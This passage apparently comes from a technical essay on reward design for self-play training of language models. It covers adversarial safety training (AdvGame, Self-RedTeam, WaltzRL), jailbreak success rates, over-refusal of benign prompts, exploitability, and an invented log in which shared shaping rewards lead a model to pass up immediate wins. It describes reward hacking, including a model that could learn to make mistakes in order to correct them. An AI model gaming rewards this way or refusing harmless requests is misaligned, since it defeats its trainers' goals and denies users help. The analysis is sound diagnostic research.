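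A hard rule is the limit of an increasingly heavy penalty. Hongler and Emil describe it with an imaginary adversary who can multiply a player's reward by any nonnegative number. The adversary chooses 0 if the reward is positive and an enormous number if it is negative, so the player must keep the reward from going negative but gains nothing by raising it above 0. The player then has no reason to collect the reward again on every turn.

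Their language also softens the rule by letting a player whose move breaks a constraint try again, up to a small number of failures. This keeps one mistake from deciding the game or giving the opponent an unearned gain, but it also gives the player less reason to get the format right the first time.

### When to keep a shared term

Subtraction would defeat the purpose of some terms. In Language Self-Play, for example, the trainer wants both models to gain from clear queries. The choice depends on whether competition is the goal or only a way to produce good training data. A chess program should try to win, and the argument about honesty in Irving and colleagues' debate proposal requires a zero-sum reward. In safety training, by contrast, the attacker serves only to improve the defender.

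Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue against zero-sum training in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. In their system, AdvGame, an attacker rewrites a harmful or benign request and a defender answers it. The defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by provoking gibberish, which is neither compliance nor good deflection. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy and leaves the defender weak against real attacks.

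They instead swap the criteria, so that the attacker gains from compliance on a harmful request and from deflection on a benign one. The invented scores below, for a harmful request, show the effect.

| Defender's answer | Defender (deflection) | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, AdvGame | Total, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 9 | −9 | 0 | 9 |
| Harmful instructions | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
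| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum reward gives the attacker the same score for eliciting harmful instructions as for eliciting gibberish, while AdvGame's reward scores the instructions higher. Both players then do better by avoiding gibberish, which the trainer also wants, but their interests are otherwise still opposed.

AdvGame also uses a hard rule instead of Self-RedTeam's reward for keeping the original request's label. A judge checks whether each rewritten request keeps the original's meaning, and a rewrite that fails always loses to one that passes.

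Paulus and colleagues compare AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, whose outcome reward is zero-sum. The table gives the share of adversarial prompts that drew a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B on three test sets. In the main version of AdvGame, a judge compares two answers, and slowly moving averages of the two models generate the training text.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
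| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame, main version | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Main version, answers scored one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Main version, without averaged models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

AdvGame's main version is much safer than Self-RedTeam, but the reward may not be the reason. The GRPO version is the closest match to Self-RedTeam, and it is only 1.9 percentage points better on HarmBench. It also gives the attacker and defender separate parameters, so even that difference may not come from the reward. Removing either the side-by-side judge or the averaged models undoes most or all of the main version's advantage on HarmBench, although the reward stays non-zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues do not report a direct test, in which the main version would get a zero-sum reward and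 nothing else would change.

The safety figures also need to be checked against refusals of benign prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the GRPO version cut harmful answers on HarmBench to 1.7%, but it answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, down from 98.8% before training. The main version answered 69.9% and Self-RedTeam 72.8%.

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the opponent. It trains a conversation model together with a feedback model that comments on its answers. The paper describes this method, WaltzRL, as a positive-sum game because filters that block every risky answer also block harmless ones, whereas useful feedback can repair an answer that is unsafe or needlessly refuses.

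The conversation model earns 1 for an answer that is safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's main reward is the improvement it brings about:

reward for the revised answer − reward for the first answer

It receives this only if it also labelled the first answer correctly. Without that condition, its labels became less accurate during training.

The next table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless prompts.

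| Setup | Harmful answers to attacks | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Conversation model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Both models, untrained | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| WaltzRL, conversation model frozen | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL, feedback rewarded for the revised answer alone | 8.4% | 6.7% |

Training the two models together clearly helps. But Zhang and colleagues don't compare WaltzRL with a zero-sum system, so their results don't show that cooperation beats competition. WaltzRL also keeps both models running after training, while Self-RedTeam and AdvGame deploy only the defender.

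Even an openly cooperative game can reward the wrong kind of cooperation. Zhang and colleagues write their overall objective as the sum of both models' rewards. This sum is higher for a bad first answer followed by a good revision than for a good first answer, because only the bad answer lets the feedback model earn an improvement reward. Their training avoids this by crediting each model only with its own reward. A single model that filled both roles and was trained on the summed rewards could learn to make mistakes in order to correct them.

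### Checks during and after training

The first check is to log the shared part of each added term separately, at its training weight. A single total can hide a problem because a rising format reward and a growing KL penalty may cancel. For terms that accrue on every turn, the log should also record the amount per turn and the number of turns. If the amount per turn rises, the players may only be writing better-formed replies. If the number of turns rises while the amount per turn stays the same, the extra reward comes from longer games. The log should include the sum of the outcome rewards, because if that sum varies, the game's own scoring has an error that no remedy for an added term will fix.

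The next things to check are game length, the draw rate and early endings. Per-turn bonuses favour long games, while per-turn penalties favour short ones and quick draws. All of these measures also change for harmless reasons. Games get longer when players defend better or stop making illegal moves, and the drop in illegal moves probably explains much of the early growth in the length of SPIRAL's games. Good players draw more often at tic-tac-toe, and a model that has learned to exploit its opponent's mistakes finishes games sooner.

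A more direct measure is how often the model plays an immediate winning move when it has one. Better defence would not easily explain a fall in this rate. The fall can still be harmless if the model wins a few moves later, so the trainer should also record how those games ended.

The third check is to retrain with the term's weight at zero and at twice its usual value, using several random seeds per weight. If games get shorter without the term and longer with the double weight, the term is very likely the cause. This does not prove that the seats are responding to a shared gain, because an entropy bonus also makes play more random in each state, and random play can lengthen games without either seat steering toward a later bonus. A fourth set of runs, at the usual weight but with the opponent's term subtracted, helps distinguish these explanations. If the long games disappear in those runs,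 the shared gain probably caused them. If they remain, the term's direct effect on each seat's choices is the likelier cause.

This check can mislead when the code divides returns by their standard deviation, since doubling the weight may then change very little.

The fourth check is cross-play, in which the model plays opponents from separate training runs, in both seats. Two copies of a model can learn a habit that benefits both, such as leaving a won game unfinished. An opponent trained without the added term has no incentive to cooperate. If the model does well against its own copies but loses to such opponents, self-play has hidden a weakness. The added term may not be the cause, though, since a separately trained opponent may use openings that never came up in the model's training.

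How robust AdvGame's defender appears depends on the attacker used to test it. With ten attempts per request, the attacker it had trained with drew harmful answers from the Qwen defender on 11.3% of requests. Two existing methods that write readable attacks succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0%. GCG, which searches for strings that people cannot read, succeeded on 25.3%, slightly more than the 23.4% it achieved against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues state that they trained only against readable attacks, but testing against the training partner alone would not have revealed the weakness to GCG.

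### Exploitability and the strength of regularisation

Cross-play results depend on the opponents, and they can go in circles, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. In small games a trainer can avoid this by computing exploitability, which is what a best-responding opponent would win on average if it played half its games in each seat. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as

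[max J(π₀′, π₁) − min J(π₀, π₁′)] / 2

where J is seat 0's expected outcome reward, π₀ and π₁ are the policies under test, the maximum is over every policy π₀′ for seat 0, and the minimum is over every policy π₁′ for seat 1. At a Nash equilibrium the result is 0. In Matching Pennies with p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, the best reply in seat 0 is always heads, which wins 0.4 on average, and the best reply in seat 1 is always tails, which wins 0.2. The exploitability is 0.3.

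Exploitability should be calculated without the added terms, so that it measures only the original game. If a term is capped at C, exploitability cannot exceed C at an equilibrium of the game that includes the term. A higher figure means that training has not reached an equilibrium or that some other term is distorting play.

Low exploitability does not rule out a shared gain, because a player that always wins two moves later than it could have is no easier to beat. High exploitability may be due only to too little training. Exploitability is most useful for comparing runs that differ in one term.

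Researchers long computed exploitability mostly for very small games, such as Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes it exactly, in about 30 to 90 seconds, for games with up to 27 million decision situations. They tested seven algorithms on five such games, using 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. The games were Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. For larger games, a trainer can only get a lower bound on exploitability from trained opponents, as in the NashDreamer tests.

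PPO, magnetic mirror descent and a close relative of PPO performed best. R-NaD, which uses an opponent-subtracted reward, sometimes matched them but usually did worse. Subtraction therefore does not seem necessary for strong play in these games. The study does not show that subtraction is harmful, because R-NaD differs from the other methods in many ways and might have improved with longer training or other settings. Four of the five games are also very similar.

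The strength of regularisation had a large effect. For PPO and the two similar methods, average exploitability was lowest with entropy weights between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Other settings also varied between these runs, so the averages do not completely isolate the effect of the entropy weight, but they are consistent with the instability that Perolat et al. and Ota et al. saw at low weights.

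An agent trained with the entropy weight at zero may play badly for a reason unrelated to any shared gain. A better comparison keeps the weight fixed and puts the entropy term in the reward in one run and in the loss in the other.

Trainers also should not copy the best weights from the loss to the reward, or the reverse. PPO usually has its entropy term in the loss. If the term were in the reward, a weight of 0.05 would add 1.04 to each seat's total reward in the earlier nine-move example, more than the difference between a draw and a win. A weight of 0.2 would add 4.15, about twice the difference between losing and winning.

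### An invented training log

The figures below are invented. A language model learns a board game through self-play, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A seat that makes an illegal move loses. Each seat's reward, counted to the end of the game, also includes 0.02 for every valid reply, minus a KL penalty. The two shared-part columns give the average per seat.

| Step | Replies per game | Illegal endings | Draws | Immediate wins taken | Shared part, format | Shared part, KL | Wins against a fixed opponent |
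|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 60% | 5% | 70% | 0.05 | 0 | 20% |
| 200 | 12 | 5% | 15% | 95% | 0.12 | −0.02 | 55% |
| 400 | 14 | 1% | 20% | 96% | 0.14 | −0.03 | 66% |
| 600 | 24 | 1% | 22% | 61% | 0.24 | −0.05 | 64% |

The log shows nothing alarming up to step 400. Games more than double in length and the format reward rises with them, but illegal endings nearly vanish and the model gets much stronger. The increase in draws also fits with better defence.

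Between steps 400 and 600, games grow by ten replies, although there are hardly any illegal endings left to remove and the model is no stronger. It now takes only 61% of its immediate wins. Draws barely change, so most of the wins it passes up must still come later in the game. Each seat plays five more turns, which adds 0.10 in format reward and about 0.02 in KL penalty, for a net gain of 0.08. Under the earlier condition for playing on, a leader gains from this delay if its chance of still winning is above 96%.

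The trainer then repeats the whole run with different versions of the format reward. These results, also invented, are averages over five seeds at step 600.

| Format reward | Replies per game | Illegal endings | Immediate wins taken | Wins against independently trained opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0 | 15 | 4% | 95% | 58% |
| Usual weight | 24 | 1% | 61% | 57% |
| Double weight | 31 | 1% | 44% | 49% |
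| Usual weight, opponent's reward subtracted | 15 | 1% | 96% | 60% |

Games get longer as the shaping weight rises, and the long games disappear once the code subtracts the opponent's reward, so the likely cause is that both players could gain shaping reward together. At the usual weight, this wastes turns but barely weakens the agent. The difference between win rates of 57% and 58% is within noise, since 1,000 test games give a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, before counting the variation between seeds. The drop to 49% at double the weight is probably real.

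Removing the formatting reward would be the simplest remedy, but three more games in every hundred would end in an illegal move. Subtracting the opponent's formatting reward from each seat's own keeps the better formatting, but it also rewards each seat for its opponent's invalid replies, which already lose the opponent the game. The trainer could instead give each seat its average formatting reward per turn, then check that the model goes back to taking its immediate wins.
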